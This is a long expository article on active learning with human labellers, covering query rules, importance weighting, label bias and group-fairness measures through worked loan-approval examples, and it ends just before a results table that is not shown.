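# Active Learning with Human Involvement: How It Shapes AI Outcomes and What It Can Correct in Biased Data

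## What active learning is, where people enter it, and what bias means

Active learning trains a machine-learning model in rounds. In each round, a rule picks the examples whose labels should help the model most, a person (or, increasingly, another model) labels them, and the developers train the model again on the enlarged set. The method suits tasks where raw data is plentiful but labeling takes a lot of work, such as speech recognition. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that labeling one minute of audio takes about ten minutes for words and nearly seven hours for individual speech sounds.

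Developers mostly adopt active learning to reduce the number of examples people must label. Because a selection rule chooses those examples, the labelled data is no longer a fair sample of the population. Depending on the rule, this can fill gaps in unbalanced data or create new ones. The people who label the examples pass on their mistakes along with their knowledge. Whether active learning can correct biased data therefore depends largely on whether the problem is in the mix of examples or in their labels.

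Statisticians had the idea first. In optimal experimental design, they work out in advance which measurements will be most informative when each one costs money. In computer science, Dana Angluin studied "membership queries" in 1988, in which the learning program makes up its own examples and a teacher classifies them. This proved awkward with human teachers. Settles recounts that when Baum and Lang tried it on handwriting in 1992, many of the generated images were hybrids that no one could read as a character. Choosing among real examples avoids this problem. Lewis and Gale (1994) did so with news headlines in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, and called their rule uncertainty sampling. By 2009 there was enough work on active learning for a large survey, and Settles wrote what was, to the author's knowledge, the first.

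### One round, step by step

Lewis and Gale's loop has barely changed since. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) ran it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, and their settings are a convenient example.

1. The researchers train a first model on the starting set, here 20 labelled images balanced across the ten digits.
2. They run that model over the pool, meaning the images still without labels. For each image the model outputs ten probabilities, one per digit, and the query rule turns these into a single score.
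3. The rule takes the ten images with the highest scores. This is the batch.
4. A labeller names the digit in each.
5. The ten images join the labelled set, the researchers train a new model on all of it, and the loop returns to step 2.

They went round a hundred times. With the best of their query rules the model got down to 5% error after 295 images. Random sampling, which draws from the pool with equal probability and is the usual yardstick, needed 835. (Both figures are averages over three repetitions, and leave out 100 further labelled images that the researchers used for tuning.)

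### How the query rule chooses

Uncertainty sampling sends the labeller the examples about which the current model is least sure. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) ranks it as probably the simplest rule and the most used. A common measure of unsureness is entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\log_2 p(c\mid x),$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for example $x$. Take three loan applications with predicted repayment probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The first has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. The second comes to $-(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3)$, about 0.88, and the third to about 0.47. The 0.5 application goes to the labeller first and the 0.9 one may never go at all. With only two classes this is the same as picking whatever lies nearest 0.5, which is what Lewis and Gale did.

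Settles gives a toy demonstration with 400 points from two overlapping clouds. A classifier trained on 30 random labels reached 70% accuracy, and one trained on 30 labels chosen by uncertainty reached 90%. But the rule has known weaknesses. It can waste labels on points near the decision boundary that resemble nothing else in the pool. It also relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which Lewis and Gale warned tends to be too low when it comes from a single classifier. The second weakness is probably more serious for biased data, because if a model makes confident but wrong predictions about a group of people, the rule skips those people, as it does the 0.9 application.

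BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, tries to separate ignorance from noise. A prediction of 0.5 can mean that the model has not yet learned the answer, or that the case really is a coin toss and no amount of data will settle it. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, therefore consider many models at once, all plausible given the labels so far, and score each example by

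$$H[y\mid x,D]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\big[H[y\mid x,\theta]\big].$$

Here $D$ is the labelled data and $\theta$ denotes the parameters of one plausible model. The first term is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, and the second is the average of their separate entropies. If every plausible model gives an application 0.5, both terms equal 1 and the score is zero, because a label would not help choose between the models. If instead half the models give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the first term is still 1, but each model has an entropy of only 0.47, so the score is 0.53. The models disagree, each with some confidence, and a label would show which of them to drop. Gal and colleagues get their collection of models from a single neural network, which they run many times with random parts switched off. On MNIST, BALD did only slightly better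 than plain entropy, reaching 5% error after 335 images rather than 355. A simpler rule, which picks the images whose most likely digit has the lowest probability, did best, at 295. But handwritten digits are mostly unambiguous, so this was a weak test of the case BALD was designed for.

Diversity sampling starts from a different worry. Retraining a large network after every single label is impractical, so labels arrive in batches, and the ten most uncertain examples may be ten near-copies of one another. *BatchBALD* (2019) shows how bad this can get: where the pool contains repeated images, taking the top BALD scores one by one collects the copies of a single informative image and does worse than random sampling. Its remedy is to score the batch jointly. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, drop uncertainty altogether and ask for coverage. They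 choose the batch so that the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest labelled neighbour is as small as possible:

$$\min_{s^1}\;\max_i\;\min_{j\in s^0\cup s^1}\Delta(x_i,x_j).$$

In this expression $s^0$ is the set already labelled, $s^1$ the new batch (of limited size) and $\Delta$ a distance. They prove that this largest distance, the covering radius, limits how far the model's average error on the whole pool can exceed its error on the labelled part, provided the model fits its labelled examples perfectly and its loss changes smoothly from one example to the next. A label that leaves the radius unchanged does not improve the guarantee. Coverage does not depend on how many examples lie in a region, so it should help a small group that the model represents as distinct from the rest of the data, but it would do little for a small group that the model represents as similar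 to the rest.

None of these rules reliably beats random selection. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes, from a review of earlier work, that they often fail to do so on text and on tasks that combine text with images, frequently because of what the pool contains.

### Where people enter

Human judgement enters the loop at several points besides labelling, though the textbook diagram shows only the labeller. The earliest is the choice of starting set. Lewis and Gale began each run with three randomly drawn examples of the category they wanted the model to recognise, and repeated every run ten times with a different three. When the three were badly unrepresentative, the loop took a long time to find more members of the category. Even starting sets of equal quality could lead the loop to search different regions first. Lewis and Gale noted that a teacher might instead suggest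 words typical of the category, and avoided this only to keep the experimenters' own preferences out of the results.

People can also search for examples themselves. If one text in a thousand belongs to a category and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no text from that category, but someone who knows the subject can often find one in a minute. People can also look outside the pool, which a query rule by definition cannot do. This matters whenever the pool is missing a group.

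People also provide the labels, which are the focus of nearly all the classical work. Later, a person may inspect what a prediction is based on, find that a loan model relies heavily on postcode, and mark the postcode as irrelevant so that the developers can train the model to ignore it. This corrects the model's reasons and provides information that a label of "repaid" or "defaulted" does not. Finally, someone decides what the query rule should maximise. Entropy takes no account of which group an applicant belongs to, but a developer who cares about differences between groups can write a rule that selects queries whose labels are likely to narrow them. Choosing the rule is therefore a judgement about values as much as about statistics.

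The standard loop assumes that the labeller is always right. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) splits this into two assumptions, that each example has a single true label and that the labeller supplies it without error. It adds a third, that every label costs the same. Experiments often make the labeller right by construction. Lewis and Gale's "teacher" was a program that looked up keywords already attached to Associated Press stories. Those keywords were not very good labels, since the category meant for financial bonds also included stories about Julian Bond, the civil rights leader, and an ornithologist called James Bond. Lewis and Gale reasonably accepted these flaws because they were comparing sampling methods, and the same flaws affected all of them.

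Outside such a comparison, these flaws matter. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) points out that a mislabelled example enters the training data, where it spreads its error and may introduce bias. In an active learning loop, it also influences which examples are selected next. Language models used in place of people can also produce unreliable labels. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) reports results comparable to human labelling from a mixture of several language models, but its method needed extra components to detect their unreliable labels. Competent labellers may also disagree without any of them being wrong, in which case the example has no single true label.

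### Three things that go by the name of bias

Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Half its applicants belong to group A and half to group B, but of its 1,000 labelled past loans 900 went to group A. This is selection bias: the mix in the labelled data differs from the mix in the population. The obvious cure is to label more files from group B, if the pool has any. (Banks have a particular difficulty here. They never find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid, so for those applicants there is no label to buy.)

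Data can also contain a false link between group and outcome, which is harder to see than a shortage of examples from one group. *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?* (Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two problems. If nearly all the group B files in the bank's data are defaults, the model may learn to predict default from group membership itself. Adding more files drawn in the same way will not fix this, but adding group B files for loans that were repaid might.

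Now suppose the mix is fine but the bank's staff keep uneven records. When a customer from group A misses a payment, staff call, agree on a new date and eventually record the loan as repaid, but when a customer from group B does the same, they record a default. This is label bias, and each additional group B file now adds another label from the same unreliable source. An ordinary query rule cannot detect the problem, because it uses the applications and the model's probabilities and treats the recorded label as the truth. Someone has to check the payment history. A related fault is choosing the wrong target label. If the bank wants to predict whether a customer will repay but trains its model to predict whether a loan officer approved the loan, every label can be accurate and still record the wrong thing.

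Group disparity, by contrast, is a property of the trained model. For example, the model may make more mistakes on group B or approve fewer of its members. Either fault in the data can cause a disparity, but a disparity does not prove that the data is faulty. If people in group B have more irregular incomes, their repayments may be harder to predict, and the model will do worse on them even with a perfect mix and perfect labels.

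### Measuring a group disparity

There are several ways to measure a disparity, and they can give conflicting results. Here is how the bank's model might treat 200 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 48 | 32 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 4 | 6 |

Demographic parity requires a model to give positive predictions, here approvals, to the same share of each group: $P(\hat y=1\mid A)=P(\hat y=1\mid B)$, where $\hat y$ is the prediction. The model approves 52 of the 100 applicants in group A and 38 of the 100 in group B, so it misses demographic parity by 14 percentage points.

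Equal opportunity applies only to people who should be approved. It requires equal true positive rates, $P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,A)=P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,B)$, where $y$ is the actual outcome. The model approves 48 of 60 good borrowers in group A and 32 of 40 in group B. Both rates are 80%, so the condition holds.

The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups' shares of correct predictions. The model correctly predicts 48 repayers and 36 defaulters in group A, or 84%, and 32 repayers and 54 defaulters in group B, or 86%. The gap is 2 points in favour of group B, which has fewer approvals. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues call this measure "predictive parity", but other writers use that name for equal precision, where precision is the share of approved applicants who repay. The model's precision is 92% for group A and 84% for group B.

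A flawless model would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. Its accuracy and true positive rates would be perfect, but it would still miss demographic parity by 20 points. So a claim that a query rule "reduces bias" means little unless the measure is specified.

The results also depend on whose labels the measure uses. Suppose that ten of the 60 people in group B whom the bank's staff recorded as defaulters actually repaid, and that the model turned all ten down. Group B then has 50 good borrowers, of whom the model approved 32. Its true positive rate is 64%, against 80% for group A, and the model's accuracy on group B drops from 86% to 76%. An auditor using the bank's records would have found a true positive rate of 80% in both groups and concluded that the model satisfied equal opportunity. Demographic parity is unaffected by the labeling errors because it compares only approval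 rates, which remain 52% and 38%.

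## What theory says selection can and cannot correct

Active learning creates selection bias even when it starts from a representative sample, because it favors informative examples over typical ones. This bias often does little harm, but it can lock a model into a mistake that no number of further labels will fix. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a small example that shows how this happens.

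### The cluster that never comes up

Their data lie on a line in four clusters, and the model can only choose a cut-off, labelling everything above it positive and everything below it negative. In the bank example, the line is recorded income and the model approves everyone above the cut-off. The poorest 45% of applicants default. Just above them are 5% who all repay (for example, market traders who take part of their earnings in cash). Another 5% have middling incomes, and the lower half of them default while the upper half repay. The richest 45% repay.

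The best cut-off sits just below the traders. It wrongly approves the lower half of the middle cluster and makes no other mistakes, for an error of 2.5%. If the bank starts with ten random labels, there is about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that all ten come from the two big clusters. The first cut-off then lands roughly halfway between them, among the middling incomes. Uncertainty sampling selects the applicants nearest the cut-off, so everyone it selects from then on has a middling income. The cut-off settles where the middle cluster turns from default to repayment, and the model rejects every trader, for an error of 5%. More labels would not help, because none of them would belong to a trader. Statisticians call such a learner inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited labels it does not reach the best model available to it.

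The bank could not detect the problem from its labelled data, because the final model classifies every labelled file correctly. The model confidently predicts that the traders will default, because they sit well inside a region where every labelled file is a default. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in data with many features, where there are more places such a cluster could be missed.

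One way to avoid this problem is to stop relying on a single model. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes learners that keep every cut-off compatible with the labels so far and query any example on which two of them disagree. After ten labels from the two big clusters, every cut-off between those clusters is still possible. Some approve the traders and others do not, so the learner asks for the traders' labels. The drawback is a smaller saving in labels. If some cut-off classifies everyone correctly, a learner can find it by repeated halving, with about 20 labels where random sampling would need a million. If no available model is perfect, the learner may still need a constant fraction of the labels random sampling would use, roughly equal to the best achievable error rate. Nor can anyone list all the plausible settings of a large neural network. Collections of models like the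 one behind BALD are a rough substitute, but a few dozen networks trained on the same ten labels may well agree about the traders.

Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy is to arrange the unlabelled pool into a tree of clusters, draw at random within clusters, and move on from a cluster once its labels look nearly uniform. A few random draws among the traders would expose the mistake. If the pool divides into $m$ nearly pure clusters, the number of labels needed grows only in proportion to $m$. But suppose half the pool is a cluster with 5% minority labels and the other half is an even mixture. The method then draws ten times as often from the mixture, which is wasteful if the mixture is pure chance and the other cluster would have split cleanly. The method also needs the traders to form a cluster, which they won't do if their recorded features look like everyone else's.

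### Weighting the answers

These methods find the missing cluster, but a labelled set can still contain clusters in the wrong proportions. Survey statisticians have long corrected for this by weighting. A pollster who deliberately over-samples one region, for example, gives each person there less weight.

Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 10% of the 800 applicants in group A and 40% of the 200 in group B. That makes 80 errors in each group and 160 in all, a true error rate of 16%. An auditor checks 50 people from each group and finds, on average, 5 errors in group A and 20 in group B, which suggests an error rate of 25%. But each person from group A stands for 16 applicants (800/50), and each person from group B for 4 (200/50). With those weights,

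$$\frac{16\times 5+4\times 20}{1000}=16\%.$$

The weighted estimate from the uneven sample has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points here, about the same as an ordinary random sample of 100 would give. The uneven sample also gives the auditor a more precise estimate of group B's own error rate, with a standard error of 6 points rather than the 10 points expected from a random sample, which would include only about 20 people from group B.

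Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, turned this into a complete learning method. Examples arrive one at a time. For each example $x_t$ the rule sets a probability $p_t$, which may depend on everything seen so far, and the learner tosses a coin with that probability. On heads it obtains the label and gives it a weight of $1/p_t$. After $T$ examples, the estimated loss of a candidate model $h$ is

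$$L_T(h)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell\big(h(x_t),y_t\big),$$

where $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner obtained the label and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Since $Q_t/p_t$ averages 1, the estimate is right on average however skewed the selection. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains why an exact correction is possible: the learner sets the odds itself, so it knows precisely how biased its sample is. (Someone who inherits a skewed data set usually has to guess.)

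Being right on average does not guarantee that the learner finds the best available model. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that it eventually will if $p_t$ never falls below some fixed minimum. This rules out the trap with the traders, because they would eventually be selected. But in the worst case the method needs $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, which for a minimum of 5% is 800 times as many. It can need so many because the estimate has high variance. A label with a 1% chance of selection counts a hundredfold, so one unusual applicant can change the estimate substantially.

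Their better version sets $p_t$ to the largest difference in loss, on that example, between any two models still under consideration. Only examples on which these models nearly agree then get large weights, and those examples do little to change the models' ranking. With this choice, the method needs no fixed minimum and is never much worse than supervised learning. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) still analyses the basic scheme, with the same $1/p$ weights.

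### Weights for a fixed pool

Most active learning draws from a fixed pool and never picks the same example twice, so the chances change with every draw and plain $1/p$ weights no longer give the right answer. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights that do. Their estimator is called LURE, for "levelled unbiased risk estimator":

$$\tilde R_{\text{LURE}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\mathcal L_{i_m},\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

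Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ the number of examples to be labeled, $\mathcal L_{i_m}$ the model's loss on the $m$-th example selected, and $q_m$ the probability that the rule assigned to that example just before drawing it. Random sampling would give each of the $N-m+1$ remaining examples a probability of $1/(N-m+1)$, so the bracket would be zero and the weight exactly 1. On the first draw from a pool of 1,000 files, with 100 to be labeled, a file that the rule made ten times more likely to be drawn than under random sampling gets a weight of about 0.19, and one that it made ten times less likely gets about 9.1.

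The condition is that every unlabelled file has a non-zero chance of selection at every step. If some files have no chance, the estimate is too low by exactly their contribution to the average loss. For example, the model that rejects the traders makes all its errors on them. If the rule can select anyone except a trader, the LURE estimate of that model's error is zero on average, although the true error is 5%.

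Ordinary query rules break this condition because they always take the top-scoring example and give the others no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into selection probabilities, or picking uniformly at random a fixed fraction of the time. If one label in ten is random, the random picks have about a 40% chance of including at least one trader with a budget of 100 labels, and about a 92% chance with a budget of 500. This uses little of the labeling budget and helps guard against missing a large cluster, but it is much less reliable for a small one.

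### When the correction helps and when it hurts

Weights that remove bias from the loss estimate do not always improve the trained model. They did help in linear regression, where Farquhar and colleagues found that training on a few selected points with LURE weights gave nearly the same line as training on the whole labeled pool. They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters on an unbalanced version of the MNIST digits with some noisy labels. The weights removed the bias from the loss estimate, but the network performed slightly worse than without them. In other settings, including balanced digits and pictures of clothing, performance with the weights was similar or slightly worse.

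They attribute this to two errors cancelling out. Active learning picks hard examples, so the average loss on the labelled set overstates the loss on the population. But a flexible network partly memorises its training examples, so its loss on them understates its loss on new ones. Linear regression memorises little, so removing the first error improves the result. In the digit experiment the two errors were of similar size, so removing only the first left the second with nothing to offset it.

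There may be a simpler reason too. A network that can fit every labelled example perfectly has almost no loss left to weight. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which weighting affected larger models less than smaller ones. The harm itself seems to be a real effect, since *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) found it again on MNIST with entropy as the query rule. (That paper's own method, which adjusts for the dependence between successive selections, did improve accuracy.)

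These objections don't apply to using the weights to test a model that is already trained, because memorising is no longer an issue. Farquhar and colleagues see little downside to this use, and testers have adopted it. In the experiments of *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), estimates with LURE weights had an average error of about zero over 1,000 trials, while a version without the weights was biased. A bank with a neural network should therefore probably use the weights when auditing it, but be wary of using them in training. Many developers seem not to correct the bias at either stage. Of 15 well-cited papers on active learning for images that Farquhar and colleagues examined, only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

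The weights also restore only the population average, and a model with a low average error can still have a large gap between groups. In the audit above, group B supplied half the labels but carries only a fifth of the total weight. If the bank had over-sampled group B so that its model would serve that group better, training with these weights would undo part of that effort.

### Data that someone else selected

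A bank usually has years of loan records, but they show outcomes only for the applicants whom past loan officers approved. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019), in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, studied this situation, using the example of a treatment that doctors had given only to certain kinds of patient. The learner has $m$ logged examples and knows the policy $Q_0(x)$, the probability that someone with features $x$ received a label. It can also choose which of $n$ new examples to label, and these new examples represent the population.

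Weighting the old records by $1/Q_0$ removes the bias but brings back the variance problem. If the bank approved only 5% of applicants of some type, each one on record counts for 20. Yan and colleagues control this partly by discarding records whose weights exceed a threshold, accepting a little bias in exchange, and partly by pooling the old and new data as though one mixed policy had selected all of it. Each label then gets a weight of

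$$\frac{m+n}{m\,Q_0(x)+n\,Q_1(x)},$$

where $Q_1$ is the probability of querying a new example. With 10,000 old records and 1,000 new applicants, all of the rare type queried, the weight drops from 20 to about 7. Even a type that the bank had never approved gets a finite weight of 11.

The learner also requests new labels where the records are sparse. In its simplest form, the rule queries a new example only if $Q_0(x)<2n/m$, which with these numbers means applicants who had less than a 20% chance of approval. The full algorithm also skips examples on which all the plausible models agree, yet its error shrinks at the same rate as if it had queried every new example. This is the clearest theoretical case of active learning correcting a selection bias that it did not cause.

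It assumes that, given the recorded features, whether an example was labeled does not depend on what the label would be. If loan officers rejected people because of something they noticed in an interview but never recorded, the approved applicants differ from the rejected ones in ways that no weight based on $x$ can capture. The new labels also have to be obtainable, which for the bank means lending to people it would normally refuse.

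### Why the same tools leave wrong labels alone

Everything so far assumes that the label, once someone supplies it, is correct. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias by comparing the recorded label $\tilde Y$ with the target label $Y^*$, the thing the developer wants to predict. There is label bias if, for some group $g_0$,

$$P(Y^*=\tilde Y\mid G=g_0)\neq P(Y^*=\tilde Y\mid G\neq g_0),$$

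so that the labels are right more often for one group than for the other. The formula is a little narrower than the idea. If staff wrongly pass 10% of group A and wrongly fail 10% of group B, the labels are right 90% of the time in both groups and the two sides are equal, though the bias is obvious. The verbal definition that Li and colleagues give, a systematic mismatch whose pattern differs between groups, does cover this case.

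The definition of label bias includes $Y^*$, so nobody can find the bias from the data alone. Someone first has to decide what the labels should mean.

Li and colleagues separate three sources of bias in labels. The first is the wrong target label, as when the bank trains on approvals instead of repayments. Similarly, a healthcare algorithm in the United States used patients' medical costs to stand for their medical needs. Because of unequal access to care, Black patients had often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. The second is unequal measurement error, where the label is meant to record the right thing but is less accurate for some people. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.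 The third is the prejudice of human labellers. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes were less likely to report gender bias in image search results. These sources can combine. A firm that uses past promotions to measure skill has the wrong target label, and that label also includes any prejudice its managers brought to the promotions.

Suppose now that the records list 40% of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. Among group B applicants with a true 70% chance of being qualified, the share recorded as qualified is $0.7\times0.6=42\%$. With 100 labels from these applicants, the bank's estimate is 42% with a standard error of about 5 points. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to half a point, but the estimate is still 42% instead of 70%.

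The query rule cannot change this, because it has to choose before it sees the label. If $v$ is the share of qualified people whom staff record as unqualified, then

$$P(\tilde Y=1\mid x,\text{selected})=P(\tilde Y=1\mid x)=(1-v)\,P(Y^*=1\mid x).$$

Importance weighting works because of the first equality. Selection changes how often each kind of person appears but not the labels within each kind, so weights can restore the original mix. For the same reason, neither selection nor weights based on $x$ can move 42% back to 70%. Uncertainty sampling may even favor applicants affected by the label bias. A group B applicant with a true chance of 90% appears to have a 54% chance, which is close to maximum uncertainty, so the rule selects the group's strongest candidates and collects more labels with the same bias.

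If staff instead flip 10% of all labels at random, a true chance of 70% appears as 66%, and one of 30% appears as 34%. Both stay on the same side of 50%, so a model that only predicts yes or no is unaffected in the long run. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this immunity, and it holds for noise that depends on neither the case nor its true label. One-sided errors can change the prediction, because under the 40% error above, someone in group B needs a true chance of more than 83% to appear above 50%. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that, in practice, models tolerate random noise but are sensitive to even modest label bias.

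Extra labellers can correct only some labelling errors. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split a labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the labeller, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Asking the same person again can average out the effect of fatigue, and asking several people can average out their tendencies if these differ. Neither removes a prejudice that all the labellers share. Adding features to a model does not reliably help either. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when a model predicts arrest as a stand-in for crime, adding a feature can make its predictions of crime worse. This can happen when the feature is linked to arrest in one direction and to crime in the other.

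The 42% result depends on two assumptions. One is that the model is flexible enough to treat group B separately, using either group membership or a feature that correlates with it, such as postcode. Suppose instead that the model must give the same estimate to everyone with the same income, that the true chance at that income is 70% in both groups, and that group A's labels are accurate. If group B supplies a fifth of the labels, the model learns about 64%. If it supplies half, the model learns 56%. Selection therefore affects the estimate in this case, and a rule that adds more of group B to balance the groups makes it worse.

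The errors also have to be uniform within the group. If one branch of the bank makes all of them, a rule that accounts for this can avoid that branch's files or send them to someone else.

### What it takes to get the true labels back

Sometimes a developer knows enough about the errors to reverse them. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study the one-sided error above, in which staff record each qualified member of group B as unqualified with probability $v$. They assume that the best possible model approves the same share of each group and is wrong at the same rate $\eta$ in both, with its mistakes spread evenly. An ordinary learner trained on plenty of this data may score highest on the flawed records by rejecting everyone in group B. Blum and Stangl show that requiring equal opportunity during training can prevent this.

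The trick is that the surviving positive labels are a random 60% of the true ones. Whatever share of the truly qualified the best model approves, it approves the same share of the recorded ones, so it still satisfies equal opportunity on the bad data. A model that rejects all of group B has a true positive rate of zero there, and could satisfy the constraint only by rejecting all of group A as well. That costs too much as long as

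$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big((1-\eta)(1-2v)-\eta\big)>0,$$

where $r$ is group B's share of the population. Take $\eta=0.3$, so that people whom the best model approves have a 70% chance of being qualified, with $v=0.4$ and $r=0.2$. The left side is 0.288, and the best model comes back. (A companion condition, which rules out approving everyone, holds too.) With these error rates the method keeps working until group B makes up about 71% of the population. All this is for unlimited data. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to any data distribution and any family of models, provided the most accurate model in the family is itself fair and robust and the bias satisfies certain conditions.

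The equalized odds constraint, which requires equal false positive rates as well as equal opportunity, fails under this kind of label bias. When the best model approves a qualified person who was recorded as unqualified, the approval counts as a false positive, so the best model appears to violate the constraint.

Weights can also work if they depend on the recorded label. Suppose half of each group is truly qualified. Blum and Stangl's formula then gives each positive label in group B a weight of about 2.3. Among the people whose recorded labels were 42% positive, positives now make up 63% of the total weight, which is correctly above half. A query rule cannot make this correction because it has to act before the label arrives.

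But the weights fail when a second bias in the data hides the first. In one of Blum and Stangl's cases, a quarter of group B is truly positive, half of those positives are labeled negative, and two thirds of the true negatives are missing from the data. If the group has 1,200 people, 150 of the 300 positives keep their label and 300 of the 900 negatives remain. The data then has 150 recorded positives among 600 people, a quarter, which is the same as the true rate. Compared with group A, group B appears to need no correction, although half its positive labels are gone. Equal opportunity still works in this case.

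Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, model the labeller differently, as someone who tries to be accurate but is biased. They assume that the true labels satisfy a known fairness condition, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they can be while violating that condition by a given amount. Training on the recorded labels with suitable weights is then equivalent to training on the true labels, with some change in the mix of cases. To find the weights, they train a model, measure how far it violates the condition, adjust the weights and train again. They write that learning the true labels is difficult without some such assumption.

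The two assumptions are not interchangeable. With demographic parity as the condition, Jiang and Nachum's version implies that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group. In Blum and Stangl's version, bias removes the same share of positive labels from everyone. Both can lower a 70% chance of a positive label to 42%, which in Blum and Stangl's version means removing 40% of positive labels. At that rate, a true chance of 30% falls to 18%, but it falls to about 12% under the matching odds factor in Jiang and Nachum's version, so a developer who picks the wrong version will misjudge the weaker candidates.

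A more basic problem is that nobody can tell from the records alone whether they are biased. A recorded positive rate of 42% fits a true rate of 70% with 40% of positives lost, a true rate of 60% with 30% lost, or a true rate of 42% with none lost. Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal true rates, so they can infer $v$ from the gap between the recorded rates. They accept that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B really do repay, and every label is correct, their method would wrongly infer that a third of group B's good borrowers are mislabelled. The errors must also be unrelated to the features. They were related in the earlier example of 200 applicants, since the model had rejected all ten of the mislabelled repayers, and so equal opportunity held for the recorded labels but not for the true ones.

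Trusted labels can settle such questions. Suppose careful investigators re-examine 100 random files from the group B applicants with a true 70% chance. On average they find 70 qualified people, of whom the records labeled 42 correctly and 28 incorrectly. That gives $v=28/70=40\%$, and dividing 42% by 0.6 recovers 70%. With so few files, the standard error on $v$ is about 6 points, so the corrected figure could easily be anywhere from 64% to 78%. The investigators also have to check the rejections, because all 28 errors are among the 58 negative labels and an audit of only the positive labels would miss them.

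Selection becomes useful again when a better labeller is available, because a rule can choose which cases that person sees. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, study a learner that can consult an expensive physician, whose labels count as correct, or a cheaper medical resident, who is sometimes wrong. Their method learns to predict where the two would differ. This works only if the available models can express that difference, which is a strong assumption. Chen (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, drops this assumption and does not need to know the weaker labeller's accuracy in advance. On corrupted-MNIST, a variant of the handwritten-digit dataset, Chen's method matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised learning with significantly fewer labels.

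## Simulations of ordinary active learning and group disparities

An ordinary query rule ignores which group an example belongs to, but it still affects how many examples from each group get labeled. In theory, uncertainty sampling could select people the model is unsure about, or it could skip a group about which the model is confidently wrong, as with the market traders above. Researchers have tested this mostly by simulation, and their results conflict.

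### The standard design

The researchers hide the labels in an already labeled dataset and reveal each one only when the query rule picks that example. Then they repeat the run with random sampling and the same number of labels, and compare the two models on test examples that neither was trained on. Revealing a hidden label costs nothing, so they can repeat the comparison with dozens of starting sets. Elie, Hillairet and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fair Active Learning* that a real labeling budget usually covers only one run.

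If a simulation runs until the pool is empty, every rule ends with the same labelled data and so with much the same model. The rules are therefore compared in the early stages, when only a small part of the pool has labels. A rule that widens a disparity at 200 labels may make no difference by 30,000.

The design also makes the task easier than it is in practice. These simulations treat the revealed label as the truth in both training and testing, so they provide little evidence about label bias. The starting set is also often unrealistically good. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) notes that researchers draw it in whatever way is convenient, although in a real project nobody knows the mix of labels in the pool. *FairBED* (2026), for example, begins each run with four labelled people, one for each combination of outcome and group, so every group starts with examples.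 Few real projects can guarantee this.

### Letters in two colours

Branchaud-Charron and colleagues reported an early encouraging result after training a neural network to tell the letter "a" from the letter "d" in computer-generated images. Each letter was red or blue, and the colour represented the group. Because a program drew the images, every label was correct, and the researchers could introduce one fault at a time. In one data set, one colour was rare, but equally rare for both letters. In the other, most "a"s were one colour and most "d"s were the other, so the network could classify most images correctly from colour alone.

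They compared BALD, which selects examples on which plausible models disagree, with random sampling and with random sampling that drew equally from the two colours. The last method requires knowing the groups. The results below come from labelling 10% of the data and testing on a balanced set.

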